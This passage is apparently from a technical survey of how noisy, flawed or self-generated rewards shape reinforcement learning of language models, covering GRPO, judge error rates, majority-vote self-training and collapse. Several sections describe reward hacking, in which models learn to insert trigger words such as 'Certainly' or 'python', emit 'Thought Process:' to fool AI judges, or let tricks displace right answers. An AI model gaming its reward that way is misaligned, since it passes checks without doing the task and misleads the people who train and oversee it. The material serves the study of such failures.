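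On Python programming problems, filtering alone raised accuracy from 27.4% to 32.0%. Adding the outside answers gave accuracies between 31.6% and 33.4%, depending on the version. There were only 374 training problems. The procedure helped the model solve more of them, but this made little difference on new problems, which the theorem does not cover.

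## How wrong can the reward be before reinforcement learning makes a model worse?

Reinforcement learning also trains on rejected answers, so wrongly rejecting a right answer does harm too. If the judge's mistakes are random, in theory training improves the model as long as the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. But many real judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, and then meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that training will help.

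### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to a question, and the judge scores each one 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable.

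If the judge accepts two answers out of eight, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two accepted answers get +1.73 each and the six rejected ones get −0.58 each. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Why the boundary is at J = 0

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what GRPO does when the judge makes random mistakes. Suppose a share e of the model's answers to a question is wrong. Right answers score the true positive rate (TPR) on average and wrong ones score the false positive rate (FPR), so the gap between them is Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, so the gap becomes J/σ.

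GRPO uses this gap to adjust the log-odds of a wrong answer. There is only something to compare if the group contains both right and wrong answers, so the average adjustment is also proportional to e(1 − e). A given change in the log-odds then changes e itself by an amount that is again proportional to e(1 − e). Together these give

de/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [e(1 − e)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the error rate falls towards zero. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. At exactly zero, the scores have nothing to do with correctness and only chance moves the error rate.

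J is positive whenever the selection ratio is above 1. This boundary does not depend on how many answers are initially wrong, unlike the breakdown point for a classifier retrained on filtered data.

Two judges can have the same J but make very different mistakes. Both judges in the table are 80% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how strongly training favours right answers, measured by J/σ for large groups.

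| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | J/σ when 90% of answers are wrong | J/σ when 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 35% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Strict | 65% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The model becomes more accurate with either judge. It improves faster with the strict judge while most answers are wrong, and faster with the lenient one once most are right. The judges would differ much more if they were used as filters. If 90% of answers were wrong, 59% of the answers the strict judge accepted would be right, compared with 23% for the lenient judge.

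Accuracy is a poor guide to J when the test set is unbalanced. If 90% of the answers in a test set are wrong, a judge that accepts 5% of the right ones and 6% of the wrong ones is 85% accurate. Its J is −0.01, so training with it would slowly ruin the model.

### "Rate, not fate"

In this theory, training with a noisy judge reaches the same result as training with a perfect one, only more slowly, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

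The equation has an exception when the model never produces a right answer to a question. Then e is 1, so the factor (1 − e) is zero and nothing changes. Like a filter, GRPO can only work with answers that the model already produces. Progress is also slow when right answers are rare, and with a perfect judge it is fastest when about half the answers are right. Training reduces diversity even when it succeeds. If a question has several right solutions, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

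Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes the final accuracy depend on J. The error rate settles where the penalty balances the effect of the reward. If J is negative, the penalty keeps the model from failing completely.

### Testing the boundary

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. The table shows the average of five runs on 594 other problems, of which the model solved about 12.8% before training.

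| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The reversal lies somewhere between J = 0, where the model barely changed, and J = −0.1, where it failed almost completely. That is close to the prediction, although the experiments included no values in between.

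The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation implies, since a J that close to zero should have only a weak effect. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, some of which exceeded the length limit and automatically scored zero. Because those answers scored zero whether or not they were correct, the true J could have been further below zero.

The experiment is weaker evidence that noise slows learning without changing the final result ("rate, not fate"). Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, so it is unclear whether they would have caught up.

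### Random mistakes in other experiments

Other experiments also found that models tolerate a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one by Lv and colleagues that reversed the scores on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 75.9% when the scores were correct. When 50% were reversed, which makes J zero, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed and J was still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee improvement, even when the errors are random.

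Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. When they reversed all the scores in 20% of groups, choosing new groups each time, the final result was within one point of the result with correct scores. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it was substantially lower. Because they had only 90 test problems, the true loss at 20% could plausibly be almost three points. Despite the title, they say their results do not establish a general limit.

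The pattern of errors also mattered. Reversing the scores of 10% of whole groups lowered the best result by 0.9 points, while reversing 10% of individual programs' scores lowered it by 3.6, though the second figure comes from only two runs. This is probably because individual errors create differences where there should be none. If all eight answers are right and the judge wrongly rejects one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages it. If the judge wrongly rejects all eight, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

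Zhou and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated their programming experiment with GRPO. With a correct judge, every attempt got the same score in 48.8% of groups, so those groups taught the model nothing. When the judge rejected a quarter of the right programs, that share fell to 14.1%, but the extra training signal was misleading. The model's attempts scored 0.608 by the true check, compared with 0.696 under the correct judge. A judge that accepted a quarter of the wrong programs had the same J and distorted the groups less. On new problems, the difference between the two kinds of error was too small to distinguish from chance.

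Rad and colleagues found false acceptances more damaging at equal J. Their model failed most problems at first, and the equation favours a strict judge at that stage. Zhou's model got much more of its training work right, which favours a lenient judge. This may explain why the two experiments had conflicting results.

### Wrong answer keys and random rewards

A mistake in an answer key stays the same every time the model trains on the question. Earlier studies had reported that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked such a dataset and found that some of its answers were correct (16.4%, according to Gupta and Joshi). After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, the trained model did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on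 correct keys. Real human mistakes in a dataset for translating questions into database queries lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

In one respect, this damage is smaller than the theory predicts. When the answer key is wrong, the judge rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong one, so J is slightly below zero on that question. Training on only such questions should make a model much worse at them, but average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were only about ten points lower than after clean training.

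Some models also improve when the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Another is that a detail of the training method amplifies habits the model already has. Researchers still disagree, but gains at J = 0 on an old benchmark are weak evidence that a model can learn from a useless judge.

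### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

A random error depends only on whether the answer is right, whereas a systematic error depends on another feature of the answer, such as its wording, which training can make more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two by adding flaws to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open models for 500 steps with each version of the checker and measured their true accuracy on new sums.

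| Planted flaw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
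| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejections did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned to do the sums.

Systematic acceptances were much worse, and the damage depended on what the models wrote along with the trigger word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with the word, but their working was still mostly sound. Their accuracy stopped improving because the checker now accepted nearly everything. Models rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code followed by a made-up result, and lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

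To find out what separates these outcomes, the researchers trained OLMo on 51 different three-word triggers. The most harmful triggers were phrases the model already used often and tended to use in wrong answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of its initial answers, and rewarding it led the model to repeat the instructions endlessly and finish with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9% of initial answers. The model stopped using it before learning to exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

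A model can't learn to exploit a flaw in the reward if it never produces the output that the flaw rewards, just as it can't learn an answer it never produces. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other models didn't harm it.

The judge's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong sums the checker accepted, leaving only errors on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

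### How a good average hides a blind spot

A judge with a high J can still ruin a model. Suppose 50% of the model's answers are right, 48% contain ordinary mistakes and 2% are wrong but use a trick, such as a particular phrase, to fool the judge. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with ordinary mistakes and all of those that use the trick. Overall it accepts 13.6% of wrong answers, so J is 0.76.

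As a simplification, suppose each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

| Round | Right | Ordinary mistakes | Tricks | Accepted by the judge | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 52% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 90% | −0.08 |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 91% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 51% | 0% | 49% | 95% | −0.10 |
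| 60 | 4% | 0% | 96% | over 99% | −0.10 |

J changes during training even though the judge doesn't, because J depends on which wrong answers the model produces. Training quickly removes the ordinary mistakes. The remaining wrong answers are nearly all tricks, which the judge accepts more often than right answers. Accuracy peaks in round 3 and then falls, while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. GRPO would change the shares of each kind of answer at different speeds, but it also favours whatever the judge accepts most often.

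This may be why unreliable triggers did less damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. When "python" fooled the checker only half the time, the models did not exploit it, probably because honest attempts soon succeeded more often. A trigger that worked 80% of the time greatly delayed learning but did not cause complete collapse.

Tricks can also displace right answers when the judge accepts tricks no more often than right answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the outcome then depends on how training on one kind of answer affects the others. If tricks share features with right answers, an update that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour tricks even more. Tricks also contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so the more common they become, the more training can reinforce them.

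In one of their simulations, this produced something like a threshold in the share of the starting model's accepted answers that were tricks. Accuracy improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. They had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the judge would reject. If the model's own answers started out in the same proportions, J was about 0.57. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right.

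### Learned reward models and AI judges

The flaws in these experiments were artificial, but AI judges have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a single punctuation mark or a stock opening can pass as a correct answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%. When researchers used a vulnerable judge as the reward, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:" and nothing else. In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into blank answers.

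Some learned reward models are strict. One mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers in a test but rejected 39% of right ones. By J alone it would be a useful judge, but those two rates don't show whether it has a blind spot. Reward models that score each step of a solution can reward style over logic. After GRPO training against one of them, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the trained model's answers. Many reward models give a graded score and so have no TPR or FPR without a pass mark, but the danger is the same if some kind of bad answer scores higher than a good one.

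More accurate judges generally train better models. Plesner and colleagues trained a model using AI judges that predicted whether its programs would pass their tests, without running them. The model scored 0.49 before training. With a 30-billion-parameter judge it reached 0.87, close to the 0.90 it reached when the tests were run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.70 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. They trained only once with each judge.

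Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a model, while judges at or below 81% made it worse. On a balanced test set, 81% accuracy means a J of about 0.62, which is far above the theoretical boundary. The model still got worse, presumably because the judges' errors were not random. These figures are not a general threshold, since a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers a model will learn to write for it.

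Models do not exploit every flaw in the reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but such programs did not become more common in 800 steps of training, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Another study planted eight biases in AI judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, so a short trial could easily have missed the exploitation.

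### Catching an exploit

Developers can't rely on the training record to reveal an exploit. Moya and colleagues prove that if the judge is the only source of information about correctness, the record looks the same whether the answers the judge accepts are right or wrong. They propose checking some accepted answers independently and using the results to steer training away from exploits. In the digit task, checking a quarter of accepted answers raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%, but the task had one simple exploit, and the checks were always right.

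Repairing the judge is harder, because removing one weakness leaves others. In the study with blank answers, retraining the judges on the inputs that had fooled them prevented the collapses, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Egashira and colleagues tried switching between the flawed checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten was mostly enough when the flaw had only stopped the model from improving. For the "python" flaw, they needed it in every second step, so using the flawed checker for the other steps reduces the resources needed for checking by at most half.

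## What happens when the model is its own judge?

Answer keys, unit tests and separate AI judges take time or money to obtain, and for the hardest problems they may not exist. A model can instead judge its own output and supply its own rewards. The judge then changes whenever the model does, as in Orgel's account of the cell, where faulty machinery builds its own replacement. The judge is also likely to accept the mistakes the model makes most often.

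### Votes and confidence

In majority voting, the model answers each problem several times, often eight, and training treats the most common final answer as correct, even if it didn't get more than half the votes. Attempts that reached this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Researchers call the answer a pseudo-label because it stands in for a label from a person or an answer key.

Voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Confidence rewards don't need this comparison because they use the model's own probabilities. Depending on the version, the reward is based on an answer's total probability, its average log-probability per token, or how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token.

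Both methods assume that a model is more consistent, or more confident, when it is right. This was not true of Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue network.

### Why the initial favourite wins

He and colleagues analysed what majority voting does to a single question, with the usual penalty for moving away from the current model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of every answer that agrees with the majority by the same constant, c, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the odds are the favourite's share divided by the share of all other answers, then

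odds after = c × odds before.

The constant c is always above 1 and is larger when the penalty is weaker. After k rounds the favourite's odds have grown by a factor of c^k, so its share approaches 100% whether or not it is right.

A real training step covers only part of this distance. The proof therefore assumes that every step makes some minimum progress and that the same answer keeps winning the vote. To check these assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 attempts at each step. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the attempts. After 50 steps, the same answer had at least 98.5%.

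The table tracks two questions with c = 2. The right answer starts at 40% on both, but the leading wrong answer starts at 35% on one and 45% on the other.

| Round | Share of right answers, rival at 35% | Share of right answers, rival at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 28% |
| 3 | 84% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

To pass the threshold on a question, the right answer must start as the most common one. The error rate alone doesn't determine the outcome, since it is 60% on both questions. A right answer that appears 10% of the time can win if the wrong answers are all different, but 49% may not be enough if one mistake is popular. With enough attempts, the vote accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one on the question where the right answer is more common than any single mistake. On the other question, it rejects every right answer and accepts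 three quarters of the wrong ones, so Youden's index is −0.75.

Chance can also decide a vote when the model makes few attempts. If it makes only eight attempts at the question with the weaker rival, the rival wins about 44% of the votes, assuming the other wrong answers are too scattered to win. The right answer still has the advantage on average, but an unlucky run of early votes could reverse that advantage.

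Confidence rewards have a similar effect. With the log-probability reward from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* and a penalty of strength 1, the best update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Repeated updates therefore concentrate the model on its single most probable text, which may not contain the most common final answer. He et al. extend their argument to rewards that increase with an answer's probability, but they only sketch a proof.

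If questions did not affect one another, this theory would also imply a limit on final accuracy. Suppose the right answer is initially the model's most common answer on 70 of 100 questions. Training would end with those 70 right and the other 30 wrong, the same accuracy the original model would have reached by voting. Accuracy might rise above 70% during training and then fall back, but it should not fall far below 70%.

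### Rise, then fall

In practice, accuracy can fall much further. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. On three sets of competition problems, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because its attempts increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

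The researchers varied four training settings for each of five kinds of self-generated reward, and the model's performance eventually declined in nearly every combination. When they combined the settings that had kept majority voting stable the longest, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers, so the model trained on it wrote less and less. Rewards that average confidence over the tokens led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and with a confidence measure that compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution.

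Taking more votes made the model collapse sooner. With 32 attempts per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, but with eight or fewer it completed a full pass through the data without collapsing. More attempts identify the most common answer more reliably, but He and colleagues argue that they also push the model towards that answer more strongly.

The results of training on one problem at a time match the theory much more closely. The researchers did this with 25 problems, rewarding the model for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model surer of its initial answer, right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

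### How questions affect one another

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answer to another, sometimes for the better. He et al. trained separate copies of a model on six problems, one per copy, for which the model's most confident answers were mostly wrong. After this training, the answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

Self-training can exceed the limit that the single-question theory implies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% of 30 competition problems right by taking a majority vote over 1,024 attempts. After training on its own votes on those problems, it averaged 68.1% with single attempts. The model's most common answer to some problems must have changed during training, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

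An older theory describes conditions under which shared structure corrects errors. In *Self-Training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier that labels new examples, retrains on its own labels and repeats. They assumed that the two classes form symmetric clouds of points. They proved that if the classifier's initial error rate is below a certain constant, repeated rounds bring its accuracy as close as one likes to the best possible.

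This is a true threshold on the starting model's error rate. The unlabelled examples supply the missing information because their positions show where the clouds are, so self-training can move a roughly correct boundary to a position between them. Right and wrong answers to mathematics problems may not form separate clouds in this way, so the constant does not carry over to language models.

Shared parameters can also spread errors. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random sets of problems, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the smaller experiments with three random seeds, and the results held. Even training on 32 problems whose initial votes were almost all wrong did not cause a collapse, and accuracy on other problems improved. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else.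 After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its original probabilities as the model trained on 32.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more detailed explanation using a model that learns N yes-or-no questions. Each question has its own parameter, and one shared parameter pushes all the answers towards "yes" or all towards "no". The shared parameter changes at every training step, while a question's own parameter changes only when training reaches that question, so it gets 1/N of the training.

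Suppose the model's more likely answer is "yes" on half the questions and "no" on the other half, so that their pulls on the shared parameter cancel. If a chance imbalance then tilts the parameter slightly towards "yes", the model becomes a little more confident on the "yes" questions and a little less confident on the "no" questions. With three attempts per question, a question's pull grows with the model's confidence until the more likely answer has a probability of about 79%, and then weakens. Below that level, the tilt therefore grows because the "yes" questions now pull harder than the "no" questions, while above it the tilt shrinks because they pull less hard.

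The result is a race. If the questions pass 79% soon enough, each keeps its own favourite. If they don't, the tilt overturns the minority and the model ends up giving the same answer to everything. Each question takes longer to pass 79% when there are more of them, so there is a critical number of questions:

critical number ≈ 2.6 / (coupling² × G)

The coupling is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer. G is the logarithm of the ratio of a question's pull at 79% to its pull at the start, so it is largest when the model starts undecided. Ding estimated the 2.6 from simulations. The table gives the simulated critical numbers for a coupling of 0.1.

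| Initial probability of each question's favourite | Critical number of questions |
|---|---|
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | 536 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| above 79% | none |

The amount of training data had a tipping point, with the chance of collapse rising from zero to one as the number of questions grew by a factor of three or four. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing. All runs started with a 20% error rate, so the initial error rate could not have predicted which ones would collapse.

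Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that compared two sums of three digits. A version in which no parameter could shift all the answers together never collapsed, but it did collapse when Ding added such a parameter back. However, forecasts based on the network before it was trained on votes were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that looked completely safe at the start collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

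A bonus for balancing "yes" and "no" answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned a different rule unrelated to the sums. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory is only a plausible explanation of what He and colleagues observed, and the critical numbers apply only to the simulations.

### Using collapse to choose a model

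Some models collapse much earlier than others. He et al. define the "model collapse step" as the training step at which fewer than 1% of a model's self-assigned rewards match the rewards it would get if graded against the true answers. By then, nearly all the model's attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer.

Seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing, under settings chosen to bring collapse on quickly. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. Measuring how long the models lasted used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training on all seven.

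He and colleagues call the correlation strong but do not report its value in the text. They say it predicts gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rates with 256 attempts and with one. Seven models are too few to show how often the method would pick the wrong one. He and colleagues also say the method needs no answer key, although their definition compares the rewards with true answers. A developer without a key would have to recognise the collapse in some other way, perhaps by checking whether the attempts all agree.

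Earlier training seems to matter more than size. The rewards of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed more than 80% accurate throughout, while those of the corresponding base model were almost all wrong by step 200. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40. If the threshold is a condition the starting model must meet, developers can train a model to meet it before self-training begins.

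### When the model also writes the questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed outside questions as well as outside answers. It uses two copies of a model. The "Challenger" writes mathematics questions, and the "Solver" answers each one ten times. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the Solver's answers agree. The Solver then trains on its own most common answers to the questions where three to seven of the ten agreed.

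The researchers checked the quality of these pseudo-labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 42.6.

| Round | Pseudo-labels that were right | Benchmark score after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 46.5 |

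The labels became less accurate even as the Solver improved. On the first round's questions, the Solver's accuracy rose from 48% before training to 61% after three rounds. But the Challenger was writing harder questions. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and only 47% of the third round's. A loop that selects questions the model is unsure about will keep selecting ones where the model's vote is unreliable.

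The falling label quality may have caused the drop in round four, but Huang and colleagues did not isolate its effect. A model can learn from labels that are 63% right if the errors are random. But these errors were the model's own most common answers, so training would have reinforced them. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the percentages are approximate.

Smaller models peaked earlier. A 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after one round, although neither it nor a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell below its starting score within four rounds. By contrast, when He et al. trained two related models on fixed sets of problems, the larger one collapsed sooner. The results might differ because the Challenger adjusts its questions to each Solver.

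A small amount of outside information seems to help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a version of R-Zero that shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the training data. It scored three points higher than R-Zero in mathematics. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the pseudo-labels from a loop that used some labelled data became more accurate over three rounds, even as the loop moved on to harder problems.

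*MM-Zero* (2026) reports a possible exception to the rise and fall. Its models, which answer questions about images, started with no outside data and were still improving after five rounds, though five rounds may have been too few to see a decline.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Sharpening applies to rewards that measure how often or how confidently a model gives an answer. A model can also check an answer for mistakes, which is sometimes easier than producing it. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying the factors to check the result is easy. If a model checks answers better than it produces them, its judgements contain information that its votes do not.

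He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained two Qwen base models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and was then prompted separately to check whether the expression used every number exactly once and equalled the target.

Both models became more accurate with this reward than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the share of correct judgements fell as the model started to exploit mistakes in its own checking. That share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base version succeeded with only one.

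These results show that a model can judge its own output without collapsing, at least on a task where checking is simple arithmetic. However, the experiment also used a program that evaluates expressions exactly, and the paper does not make it fully clear whether that program contributed to the reward. If it did, the model was not the only judge of its output.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained a model on logic puzzles without any outside judgement. In each puzzle, people either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. The model graded each of its solutions several times. A solution counted as good if a large enough share of its grades were "right", and as bad if a large enough share were "wrong". Training then made the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones.

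The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, on puzzles with two to eight people. Except where noted, the model trained on puzzles with two or three people.

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own grades, one round | 40.7% |
| Own grades, with revision of rejected solutions | 42.2% |
| Own grades, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own grades, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 44.8% |
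| True answers, one round | 46.6% |
| True answers, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 53.3% |

The model improved by training on its own grades, but one round with true answers worked better than any self-graded version. The three-round figure is also the best of four settings, and the other three scored below the 43.3% the model reached after two rounds.

Model size made a large difference. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached 52.8% when it revised its own solutions, compared with 53.6% after one round on true answers. The one-billion-parameter version started at 7.8% and rose to 8.4% at the strictest grading threshold, but got worse at the other three. True answers raised it to 12.5%. Its revisions often turned right solutions into wrong ones.

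Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before grading its own answers helps more than it harms. They tested only three model sizes, and the two smaller ones started at 7.8% and 31.0%, so the minimum could lie almost anywhere between those figures. The minimum probably depends on the task too, since other researchers have improved models as small as 1.5 billion parameters with self-generated rewards.

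Grading in words still led to some sharpening. Training raised the share of puzzles the model solved on a single attempt, but hardly changed the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts. The model had mostly become more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach.

The benefit was also smaller on problems whose answers were harder to check. When the four-billion-parameter model graded its own answers to 20,000 varied reasoning problems, including proofs and science questions, its score on MATH-500 rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect the model could not reliably spot plausible but flawed arguments.

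### Grading answers that have no key

The difficulty is greatest when a request has no single right answer, such as a request for advice or an essay, and the model has to grade quality. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a typical grading prompt, which tells the model to add one point if a response is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, a third if it answers the basic question usefully, and so on up to five.

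Yuan and colleagues let a model grade itself because a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, normally stays fixed, so its quality limits what the model it grades can learn. In their self-rewarding loop, the grading can improve too. But training rewarded the model for good answers and did nothing directly to improve its grading.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), if the judge stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and the model learns to exploit it. A successor called Meta-Rewarding therefore has the model write answers, grade them, and then grade its own grading. Training uses the results to improve both the answers and the grades. Because the same model still does all three, a preference for long or flattering answers could persist at every step.

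*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), another successor, addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution separately. This helps only if the model can recognise its own bad steps. For open-ended answers, researchers can't count how often a model recognises its own bad answers without first agreeing on what a bad answer is, and human judges often disagree about that.

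## Does the biological theory carry over to language models?

So far, filters, rewards and real data have each had their own formula. Eigen's theory combines copying errors and selection in one condition, and the parts of a self-training loop match the theory closely enough to try writing a single condition for them too. In this comparison, the model's outputs reproduce, not the model itself.

| In biology | In a self-training loop |
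|---|---|
| A gene variant | An answer, fact or skill in the model's output |
| Copying | Retraining on the output |
| Mutation | Errors that retraining introduces |
| Selection | The judge's preference for right outputs |
| Drift in a small population | Chance losses in a finite batch |
| Immigration | Real data |
| Sexual recombination | Merging two models |
| A seed bank | Stored earlier versions of the model |

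Gilestro compiled a longer dictionary of this kind and noted the evidence for each entry. His formulas for drift and immigration match simulations almost exactly and roughly match trained networks, but he has tested some other entries only in simulation, such as the harm from merging skills that depend on one another.

### A model with two types of output

A simple model shows the combined effect of copying errors and a judge. It uses Eigen's algebra, but it is an original illustration, not a published result.

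Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and a share c is right. The judge is s times as likely to accept a right output as a wrong one, so right outputs make up sc/(sc + 1 − c) of the accepted batch. Each of them then has a probability Q of surviving retraining intact. Those that don't survive become wrong, and wrong outputs stay wrong. The share of right outputs in the next round is

c′ = Q·s·c / (s·c + 1 − c).

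This is Eigen's equation for the master sequence, with the selection ratio in place of the master's advantage, so it has the same threshold. When right outputs are rare, their share changes by a factor of about sQ in each round. They persist only if

sQ > 1,

and their share then settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1).

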